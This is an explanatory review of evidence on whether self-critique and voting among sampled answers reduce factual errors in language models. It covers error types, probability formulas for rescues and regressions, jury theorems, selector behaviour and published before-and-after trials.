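# Self-critique and generate-then-select prompting against factual errors in language models: what the evidence shows about truthfulness

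## Factual errors and the two kinds of prompting used against them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers that sometimes contain false statements, which researchers usually call hallucinations. Some remedies change the model itself through further training. Others change only how people prompt it, which makes them inexpensive and open to anyone. Two kinds of prompting are widely used. In self-critique, the model drafts an answer, then is told to look for faults in the draft and revise it. In generate-then-select, the model answers the same question several times and a selector picks one of the answers. The selector may be a vote, a confidence score, the model's own judgment or a separate model trained to verify answers. Choosing the most frequent final answer is called self-consistency.

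Both kinds of prompting use a model's own output to separate its true answers from its false ones. How well this can work depends on where the false answers come from.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

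A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the letter C has a probability of 80% and D has 20%. At a temperature of 1, the software draws them at those rates. At 0.5, the odds of four to one become sixteen to one, so C comes up 94% of the time, and near zero it comes up almost always. The effect is the same if the more likely letter is wrong, so a lower temperature would then make the error more frequent.

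Repeated sampling needs a fairly high temperature, or the samples are nearly identical. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers per question at a temperature of 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0. Individual answers vary at temperatures in this range, but the most frequent answer changed between the two settings in only 2.9% of question-model pairs.

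### Slips, gaps and shared misconceptions

A slip is an error on a question the model usually gets right. For example, if the correct answer is G12C and the model gives it four times in five, an answer of G12D is a slip.

A gap is a fact the model lacks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The paper also gives a theoretical bound for models that have completed only the first stage of training. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, such a model should get at least a fifth of them wrong, because nothing else in the text lets it infer an arbitrary date.

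Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found that models often answer wrongly despite holding the required knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the difference between storing a fact and knowing it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could complete it inside its original passage, and as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models reasoned before answering, the failures fell to 11–12%. For encyclopedic facts, though not for obscure ones such as little-known people's birthdays, a strong model's errors therefore come more from failed recall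 than from missing knowledge.

A shared misconception is a wrong answer that is also the model's most likely answer, and often one that people believe too. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) traced many such errors to the training text, because a model that learns to imitate human writing also learns to repeat widespread human mistakes. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the early model GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis.

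Errors of this kind can be very stable. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that kept the same meaning across fifteen random samples and the model's single most likely response. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while perfectly repeated errors held steady or rose slightly. It is less clear how widely different models share these errors. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models failed a question from a mathematics test, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. These figures do not contradict each other, because the first counts only errors that both models repeated perfectly, while the second is based on questions that several models had already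 missed. It is therefore safest to call errors "shared" only across repeated samples from one model.

A vote over several answers removes slips, because the model's usual answer is right and outnumbers the occasional wrong one. A critique can also remove slips, provided it does not make right answers wrong. Neither method can fill a real gap in the model's knowledge. For example, if the model guesses a birthday five times, a vote only selects one of the guesses. However, disagreement among the guesses is a reason to withhold the answer.

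Facts that a model has stored but cannot readily recall fall in between. In the models Calderon and colleagues tested that were trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of these facts, compared with at most a fifth of the facts not stored. When the models could choose from a list, they did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, though most did worse when they had to produce the answer unaided. This difference is the best reason to expect some benefit from a second look, because a model may recognise a right answer it would seldom have written.

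A majority vote selects the model's most common answer, even when that answer is a misconception. Asking the model to critique its answer could catch the error, because the question "What is wrong with this claim?" may elicit a refutation that the original wording did not. But the same model writes the critique, and its most likely criticism may be no more accurate than its most likely answer.

Sorting real errors into these classes takes care. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-asked two small open models trivia questions they had missed, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. At least one version produced the right answer for 62% of the errors, while 36% persisted through every version. Although the knowledge behind the recoverable errors was within reach, most were hardly slips, because over thirty paraphrases the median recoverable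 question got a right answer only 17% of the time from one model and 13% from the other. The literature also uses "confabulation" in two conflicting senses. Farquhar and colleagues apply it to wrong answers that change with the random draw, whereas Kim and colleagues apply it to errors that survive every rephrasing.

### One question through both procedures

Take the question "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" The right answer is no. The percentages and wording below are invented for illustration.

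Suppose first that a model answers "no" 80% of the time, but its first draft is among the other 20% and says that the habit does wear down the joint. The next prompt includes this draft and asks for any factual errors. The model replies with a critique, pointing out that the popping sound comes from gas in the joint fluid and that the draft gives no evidence of wear. A final prompt asks the model to revise the draft using this critique, and it now answers "no". Researchers can score this change from wrong to right as a rescue. If the draft had been right and the model had switched to a wrong answer after the critique, they would score a regression.

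With generate-then-select, the same model answers the question five times independently. When its answers are no, no, yes, no and no, a majority vote selects "no". If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

Now suppose that another model answers "yes" 80% of the time. Its draft is the familiar warning about arthritis. The critique finds a fault, but the wrong one: the draft should mention that the damage takes years to appear. The revision duly adds this. It is longer and more careful in tone, and still false. Five samples give yes, yes, no, yes, yes, and the vote discards the only correct answer among them. This question would count towards the model's coverage, the share of questions for which at least one candidate is correct, so a better selector could have saved it. The vote could not, and now succeeds only about 6% of the time, down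 from 20% for a single sample. The same question is a slip for one model and a misconception for the other, and nothing in either procedure reveals which case applies. (Probability theory makes the conditions for a gain exact.)

Neither procedure used information from outside the model. Critique without such information is called intrinsic self-correction. An outside check adds something the model did not generate, such as a search result, a program's output or a grader's verdict. For example, adding a medical review on knuckle cracking to the critique prompt could overturn the second model's answer, even though the model's own samples favour the myth.

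Experimenters can introduce outside feedback into a test of intrinsic feedback without noticing. If they ask for a revision only when the draft was wrong, the request itself reveals information from the answer key, and the model has no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. The distinction between intrinsic and outside feedback matters most for persistent errors. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, while methods that adjusted the sampling process or checked the finished answer corrected almost none. Even 20% is modest, and outside material helps only if it contains the missing fact.

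### Accuracy, truthfulness, calibration and abstention

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Truthfulness, as Lin and colleagues define it, means asserting nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful but have an accuracy of zero, so Lin and colleagues also scored how informative the answers were. The best version of GPT-3 gave 58% true answers, but only 21% that were both true and informative. The figures for their human participant were 94% and 87%.

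Abstention means declining to answer, or leaving out a claim, because of uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, then withholds the 20 answers on which its samples disagree most, 15 of which are wrong. Accuracy over all 100 questions falls from 60% to 55%, but the share of questions on which the model asserts nothing false rises from 60% to 75%. Of the 80 answers it still gives, 69% are right. Farquhar and colleagues evaluate their method partly by this last measure, accuracy on the questions the system doesn't refuse.

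Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A model that gets a tenth of its answers right and attaches 10% confidence to each is calibrated, even though it is wrong 90% of the time. Voting can raise accuracy while making confidence misleading on particular questions. In the example above, anyone who treated the vote share as confidence would assign 80% confidence to the arthritis myth.

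Most tests reward only one of these qualities. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" makes guessing the best policy, however unsure the model is. Under this grading, a method that turned every false answer into an admission of ignorance would not raise the score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for an error. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p exceeds t. At a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly criticizes scoring correctness alone because it treats a confident error and an openly uncertain one as the same.

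When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that let the models say "I don't know", persistent confident errors fell from 36% to 4% of the missed questions. Cases of expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, though a case counted if just one of the versions tried produced an uncertain reply. The share of recoverable errors barely changed. The instruction made the models more truthful without giving them new facts.

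### The test sets

TruthfulQA, from 2021, is now mainly of historical interest. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to draw out common misconceptions. Lin and colleagues tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without filtering them this way.

*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is closer to ordinary use. It contains 16,000 yes/no questions, most of them from Google searches, such as whether there are blue whales in the Atlantic. Each comes with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. About 62% of the answers are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would score about 62%.

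GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 198 four-option questions, chosen because both expert annotators answered them correctly while most of the skilled non-experts failed. Random guessing scores 25% on average.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred subjects. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested every submitted question on leading models of the time and sent it to human reviewers only if those models failed. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse than chance on average. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to review.

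The rule favours questions that led the models to a plausible wrong answer, so the test contains a high share of misconceptions. On a small set of HLE questions with two possible answers, the models in the voting study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues scored 5.7%, where random guessing would score 50%. Voting is unusually likely to fail on such questions, so the result does not carry over directly to everyday questions or to newer models that were not used in the filtering. *HLE-Verified* (2026) also catalogues ambiguous questions and incorrect official answers in the test, on which a correct reply can be marked wrong.

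## What probability theory predicts about critique and voting

Probability theory gives exact conditions under which critique or voting raises accuracy. Only experiments can show whether a particular model meets them, because the formulas depend on quantities that must be measured, such as the share of its errors that the model corrects.

### Rescues and regressions

Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions in a test correctly. After a critique, it changes a share r of its wrong answers to right ones and a share d of its right answers to wrong ones. The right answers it keeps amount to a(1−d) of all questions, and the rescued ones add (1−a)r. The new accuracy is therefore:

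a(1−d) + (1−a)r

Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy, (1−a)r − ad. Accuracy rises if (1−a)r > ad, or equivalently if r/d > a/(1−a). In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) write the same change as the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of questions. Changes from one wrong answer to another do not affect accuracy.

The ratio a/(1−a) rises steeply with accuracy, from 1 at 50% accuracy to 9 at 90%. Suppose a critique corrects 30% of wrong answers. At 90% accuracy, this adds three percentage points, and the gain disappears if the critique also makes 3.3% of the right answers wrong. At 50% accuracy, it would have to make 30% of the right answers wrong to cancel the gain. A critique that improves accuracy on a hard test can therefore lower accuracy on an easy one.

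Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), propose using the inequality to decide whether to run another round. They tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of reasoning questions, and found that critique lowered accuracy unless d was below about 0.5%. The formula predicts a threshold this low for accurate models. At 95% accuracy, with a tenth of the errors corrected, the break-even value of d is 0.53%. With GPT-4o-mini, a prompt that put verification first cut d from 2% to zero and changed a 6.2-point loss in accuracy to a 0.2-point gain. The prompt stopped critique from making correct answers wrong, but a larger gain would also have required correcting more errors.

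Rescues and regressions can nearly cancel out. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, then critique and revise its answers. It corrected its answers to 10.56% of all questions and spoiled its answers to 9.32%, so its accuracy rose from 34.16% to 35.40%. The model corrected about one in six of its wrong answers (r = 10.56/65.84 ≈ 0.16) and spoiled more than one in four of its right ones (d = 9.32/34.16 ≈ 0.27). Accuracy rose only because the model started with almost twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

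The percentages fit a set of 161 questions, with 17 rescues (wrong answers that became right) and 15 regressions (right answers that became wrong), and the gain was not statistically significant. If the model had ignored the critique and answered each question afresh, with the same chance of being right as before, it would have produced many rescues but, on average, just as many regressions, and so no gain. The observed counts are hard to distinguish from this case.

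### Repeating the critique

If r and d stay the same from round to round, accuracy stops changing when rescues equal regressions, (1−a)r = ad. Solving for a gives the level that repetition approaches:

r/(r+d)

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to this level by 1−r−d. With Gemini's rates the level is about 37%, so further rounds would raise accuracy from 35.4% to 36.1%, then 36.5%, and never much higher. The level does not depend on the starting accuracy, so a model that began at 90% with the same two rates would also fall towards 37%.

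The limit can be much higher when answers are easy to check. In the same study, Mistral Large began at almost the same accuracy, 34.62%, on SAT puzzles, which ask for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. It corrected about half of its wrong answers and changed 6% of its right answers to wrong ones, which puts the limit near 89%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit and tested it on eight models and eight datasets, including BoolQ. They estimated the rates from a single round, and the accuracy curve they predicted from these closely matched five actual rounds. Accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. Their prompt only asked the question again, so the test is better evidence about repeated answering than about explicit criticism. They also gave models an oracle, a verifier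 that always recognises a right answer and so prevents regressions, which chatbot users don't have. With d at zero, accuracy should eventually reach 100% for any positive r, and it did converge there.

Assuming constant rates is reasonable for a single question, because the model in these experiments was given only its latest answer. Over a whole test it is an approximation, since the easiest errors are corrected first. Suppose r is 0.3 because critique corrects 60% of one half of the wrong answers and none of the other half. Ignoring regressions, the second round would correct only 17% of the remaining errors. d can fall too, as the least stable right answers are lost early. Yang and colleagues found the rates stable enough in their data, but the 37% for Gemini is extrapolated from one round and could be too high or too low.

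### Condorcet's theorem and votes from one model

The theory of voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about majority decisions in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for voters who choose between two options. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

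If three independent voters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. This exceeds p by p(1−p)(2p−1), which is positive only if p is above one half. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of five 68% and a majority of 25 about 85%. The effect reverses if each voter is right 40% of the time, and a majority of 25 is then right only about 15% of the time.

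Samples from a language model satisfy part of this, because separate runs on one question are independent draws from the same probabilities. But p differs from question to question, and on some questions it is below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for human juries. Jurors share evidence, so their votes are independent only when all the shared influences are held fixed. In some of those cases, such as when a witness lies convincingly, most jurors are more likely to be wrong than right.

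*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of votes between two options grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that the shared circumstances push p below one half. When all the votes are samples from one model, the shared circumstance is the question itself. With more samples, the accuracy of the majority vote therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model is right more often than not, plus half the share of any exact ties.

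Average accuracy does not reveal that share. Take two invented models on 100 yes/no questions:

- Model A is right 80% of the time on 70 questions and 20% of the time on the other 30. A single answer is right 62% of the time on average, and voting approaches 70%.
- Model B is always right on 40 questions and right 40% of the time on the other 60. A single answer is right 64% of the time, and voting approaches 40%.

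Model B has the better average and loses heavily from voting.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, generalised Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins. If voters are independent and more likely to choose the right option than any one wrong option, the chance that the right option wins approaches certainty as the number of votes grows.

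The accuracy of a vote can depend heavily on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, consider a pool of 20 sampled answers, eight of which are right. They draw nine at random and take the most frequent answer, breaking ties at random. The vote is right 97.8% of the time if the twelve wrong answers are all different, but 20.5% of the time if they are all the same. Since 40% of the sampled answers are right in both cases, a record of only whether each answer was correct isn't enough to predict how a vote will turn out.

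More votes can also lower accuracy when the right answer has a minority of the votes and the wrong answers are partly scattered. In another of Gui and colleagues' examples, a pool of seven answers contains two that are right, three copies of one wrong answer and two other wrong answers that differ from each other. A vote among three randomly drawn answers is right about 28% of the time, mostly through lucky draws and ties, while a vote among all seven is always wrong because the repeated wrong answer gets the most votes.

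### Correlated votes

Across a whole test, votes on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, if only because some questions are harder than others. *Odds Law* and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) express the effect as an equivalent number of independent votes. The share of right votes among n independent votes has a variance of p(1−p)/n. If the correctness of any two votes has a correlation of c, each pair adds a covariance of c·p(1−p), and the variance grows by a factor of 1+(n−1)c. The votes then vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

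n/(1+(n−1)c)

With a correlation of 0.35, 25 votes are equivalent to 25/9.4, or about 2.7, independent votes. Adding more votes barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/c, where c is the correlation, and that limit is about 2.9 here. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

This measure describes how much the vote share fluctuates, not how accurate the vote is. The correlation is 0.32 for model A and 0.375 for model B, so 25 votes are equivalent to 2.9 independent votes for A and 2.5 for B. Yet those 25 votes raise A's accuracy from 62% to 70% and lower B's from 64% to 49%. *Odds Law* also proves that if p stayed above one half on every question, correlation would only slow the vote's approach to 100% accuracy. The drop in accuracy comes from questions the model usually gets wrong.

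Voting among different models would help if they have different blind spots, but they may share them. A high correlation between their errors doesn't settle this, because the models may also err together on items that are hard for all of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) therefore estimates how often each judge model confuses one label with another at each level of difficulty. It then simulates 10,000 independent votes for every item and compares the simulated majority's accuracy with the real majority's. If the real majority is less accurate, the judges' errors coincide more often than the items' difficulty explains.

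### Coverage and the selector

No selector, a vote included, can return a right answer unless at least one candidate is right. This gives a simple product:

accuracy = coverage × the selector's success rate on covered questions

Ma and Zhang sampled 16 answers to each of 150 competition mathematics questions from three open models. At least one answer was right in 87.7% of cases, and the majority vote was right in 78.4%. The vote therefore succeeded in 89% of the cases where a right answer was available, and a perfect selector would have scored 9.3 points higher. When the vote was wrong, a right answer was among the candidates only 43% of the time. No selector could have corrected the other errors without new answers, which bring a risk of regressions.

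Adding candidates can only increase coverage. If each sample is right with probability p, coverage of that question with n samples is 1−(1−p)ⁿ. But the selector's success rate can fall, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the selector ranks above the right one. Accuracy drops when the success rate falls proportionally faster than coverage rises.

Suppose a model's answers to a question are right 40% of the time, plainly wrong 55% of the time and persuasively wrong 5% of the time. The selector picks a persuasively wrong answer if there is one, and otherwise a right answer if there is one. With n independent candidates, it picks a right answer with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.55ⁿ, which is the chance that at least one candidate is right and none is persuasively wrong.

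| Candidates | Coverage | Selector's success when covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 94% | 60% |
| 5 | 92% | 78% | 72% |
| 10 | 99% | 60% | 60% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 28% | 28% |

With 25 candidates, the right answer is almost certainly among them, yet picking the highest-scoring one gives a worse result than taking a single sample. A vote among these candidates would usually pick the right answer if the plainly wrong answers were scattered, because persuasive errors are too rare to outnumber right answers. If the plainly wrong answers all agreed, they would usually win the vote. Voting is therefore vulnerable to common errors, while picking the highest-scoring candidate is also vulnerable to rare ones.

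In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this when models judged their own solutions to school mathematics problems. The models compared solutions in pairs, and the preferred one went on to the next round. The gain from each round generally shrank as the tournament went on. Song and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to judging errors, which matter more among the solutions that survive longest.

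### Judging an answer and producing one

Self-critique, and selection by the model itself, depend on how well a model can judge an answer it has produced. Kalai and colleagues prove a link between judging and producing. They divide all plausible statements into V valid ones and E errors. Their judging task, which they call Is-It-Valid, uses a balanced mixture in which half the examples are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. The judge is the language model's own probabilities, with a cut-off: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. They then prove that:

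rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgments − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the passing statements and their total probability in the training text.

The proof considers the two ways of misjudging a statement. If an error passes, the model gives it a probability above 1/E and so generates it at least that often. If valid statements fail, some of the training text's probability lies below the 1/E cut-off, and a calibrated model must have about as much there. Valid statements below the cut-off each have a probability of 1/E or less, so together they account for at most V/E of that probability, and the rest falls on errors. The factor of two arises because valid statements and errors each carry half the weight in the mixture.

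A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid replies to errors (V/E) is about 0.5%. If the cut-off misjudges 10% of birthday claims, a calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 19% of the time.

The theorem assumes error-free training text, which makes the result stronger, because real text adds further errors. It also needs δ to be small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the first stage of training, but later training can change that. They note that a system could avoid all errors by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it would then not be calibrated in this sense. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), gave a similar bound for arbitrary facts, without prompts or the option of abstaining.

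The factor of two reflects how much easier it is to judge a claim correctly by luck than to guess an answer, so it is not evidence that models judge twice as well as they answer. A model that knows nothing about a birthday will guess wrongly 364 times in 365, but it will be wrong only half the time in a balanced test of true and false claims. Its better score on the test gives it no extra knowledge with which to correct its guess. For multiple-choice questions with C options, Kalai and colleagues prove a version with a factor of 2(1−1/C), which is 1.5 for four options and 1 for two. Judging has no advantage on a yes/no question because rejecting one answer is the same as giving the other.

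Self-critique faces a further obstacle because the errors in Is-It-Valid are random, whereas a critic has to judge errors the model actually made. The model tends to give those errors a high probability, so the cut-off would accept them. The theorem gives no reason to expect a useful critique, but it does not rule one out, because a model prompted to criticise its answer may use its knowledge in some way other than this cut-off.

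Song and colleagues measured the benefit directly as the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of a model's answers after its own judgments have filtered or reweighted them, minus the accuracy before. Suppose 40% of the answers to a question are right, and the model accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Accepted right answers and accepted wrong answers each make up 36% of the total, so accuracy among accepted answers rises to 50%. Filtering helps if the answers vary and the model accepts right ones more often than wrong ones. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap more broadly and counts a majority vote as a verifier. Under that definition, a positive gap may come entirely from agreement among samples, even if the model can't recognise a right answer.

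Song and colleagues expected almost no gap on factual questions, because producing and checking a trivia answer both depend on having learned the fact. They tested Qwen2 models on 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, sampling 128 answers per question. The largest model was right 41% of the time, and filtering by its own judgments added at most 0.3 points. No model gained a full point. But on small Sudoku grids, the same large model went from 9% to 26%. The smaller models gained nothing, even though checking a completed grid is simple, which suggests that an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier experiments, similarly concludes that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them only on tasks where answers are exceptionally easy to verify.

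Newer work finds a gap between verifying and producing some facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them as training went on. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce it before they lost the ability to verify it. A model should therefore be able to check, but not reliably recall, some facts that are neither obscure nor very widely covered.

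Davidson and colleagues found such a range in current models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, 87% of the answers it accepted would be correct, up from 50% without filtering. This estimate is optimistic because the experimenters supplied the false scores, and a model may find its own errors more convincing. The study did not test whether selecting among a model's own answers produces this gain. Asking for more reasoning did not close the gap between giving correct answers and recognizing them.

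They also found that judging is poorly suited to catching one kind of error. After further training replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Current models had a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They rejected a random song from the top ten more often than one that had held the position in question a week earlier or later. If a draft contains an outdated fact, a critic that accepts both versions is unlikely to correct it.

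## Before-and-after trials of self-critique

A before-and-after trial tests whether self-critique makes a model more accurate. Researchers ask a model questions with known answers, have it critique and revise its answers, and score both versions. Careful trials also count how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong, which gives the correction rate r and the spoiling rate d.

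### Two-step and three-step prompting

In the two-step procedure, the first prompt contains the question and the required answer format. The second repeats the question and adds the model's answer, with an instruction to check it and then keep or replace it. Stav and colleagues used this procedure for logic puzzles. In the second prompt, they told the model to act as a strict verifier, go through the puzzle's conditions one by one, and then confirm the solution or write a corrected one.

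In the three-step procedure, as in the knuckle-cracking example, the model answers, critiques its answer and then revises it. Self-critique takes two or three calls to the model per question instead of one, and each further round of critique and revision adds two more. For questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the critique prompt in the same study instructed the model to look for logical flaws, calculation errors and wrong assumptions.

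### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two papers from March 2023 made self-critique popular. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model criticise and revise its output for up to four rounds, with worked examples of good feedback in the prompt. They tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks: writing dialogue replies, reversing the sentiment of a text, speeding up code, making code more readable, inventing acronyms, writing sentences that use a long list of given words, and solving school mathematics problems. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The largest gain was in dialogue, where GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its own revised replies to its first drafts 74.6% of the time.

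None of the seven tasks Madaan and colleagues used tested factual recall. The closest was mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong, and self-critique gave almost no gain there. GPT-4's accuracy went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although only about 75% of them were right. When an outside source could tell the model that its answer was wrong, the gain exceeded five points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics and found that most failures came from the critique. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In only 6% did the model revise badly after good feedback.

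In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt the same task repeatedly. After each failure, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, and the next prompt included its last few reflections. On simulated household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer, the model solved 130 of 134, 22 percentage points more than the same agent without reflections. On the programming test HumanEval, accuracy reached 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. For code, the model wrote and ran its own tests, which is an outside check in the sense used here.

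The third result was a 20-point rise in accuracy on 100 factual questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from several Wikipedia articles. But after each attempt, software compared the answer with the official one and signalled success or failure, and the model retried only the questions it had failed. Reflection itself did seem to help, since accuracy ended eight points lower when the model was shown its previous attempt but did not write a reflection. The experiment suggests that reflection helps a model improve after it is told its answer was wrong, but could not show whether the model would have detected the error by itself.

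### The retest without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated such experiments with and without the answer key. They used three tests on which earlier papers had reported large gains: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA, this time with no articles to consult. With the key, as in the earlier work, revision stopped as soon as the answer was correct. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

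| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Without the key, round 1 | Without the key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

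The answer key prevents the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, and it also helps the model correct wrong answers. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 could not find its own mistakes and picked a random untried option whenever the key marked its answer wrong, it would gain about six points in each round and reach 88% after two. The 89.7% it scored with critique is hardly better.

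Without the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by half, partly because the prompt, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", implies that there are problems. Huang and colleagues add that the wrong options in this test tend to sound relevant, so a model prompted to find problems has plausible alternatives to switch to. They then tried three more neutral prompts on two other models. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds, depending on the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model in the experiment, was much steadier. With the mildest prompt, which was also the best and told it to verify its answer and explain, it lost half a point on each test after two rounds, or one question out of 200.

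Huang and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect no gain from self-critique. If the first prompt is good, the model's first response should already be the best it can do, and a second prompt that adds no information can only move it away from that response. This reasoning depends on the assumption that a model cannot learn anything by checking an answer that it did not already use in producing it. That may be nearly true for arithmetic or trivia, but it is doubtful for problems where checking an answer is different from finding one and much easier.

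### Weak first answers and unequal effort

An unclear first prompt can inflate a gain, as an answer key can. In the *Self-Refine* task of writing text from a long list of given words, the first prompt did not clearly state that all the words had to appear. The critique then pointed out the missing words, and coverage of the list rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

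*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi and others, turned this complaint into a general standard. It calls an experiment unrealistic if it uses information that real users lack, such as the right answer, and unfair if the model could have given a better first answer with the same resources. Excluding unrealistic and unfair experiments, the survey found no major work in which prompted self-critique succeeded on general tasks. It allowed exceptions for tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check separately, as in Chain-of-Verification, which has the model write and answer its own checking questions.

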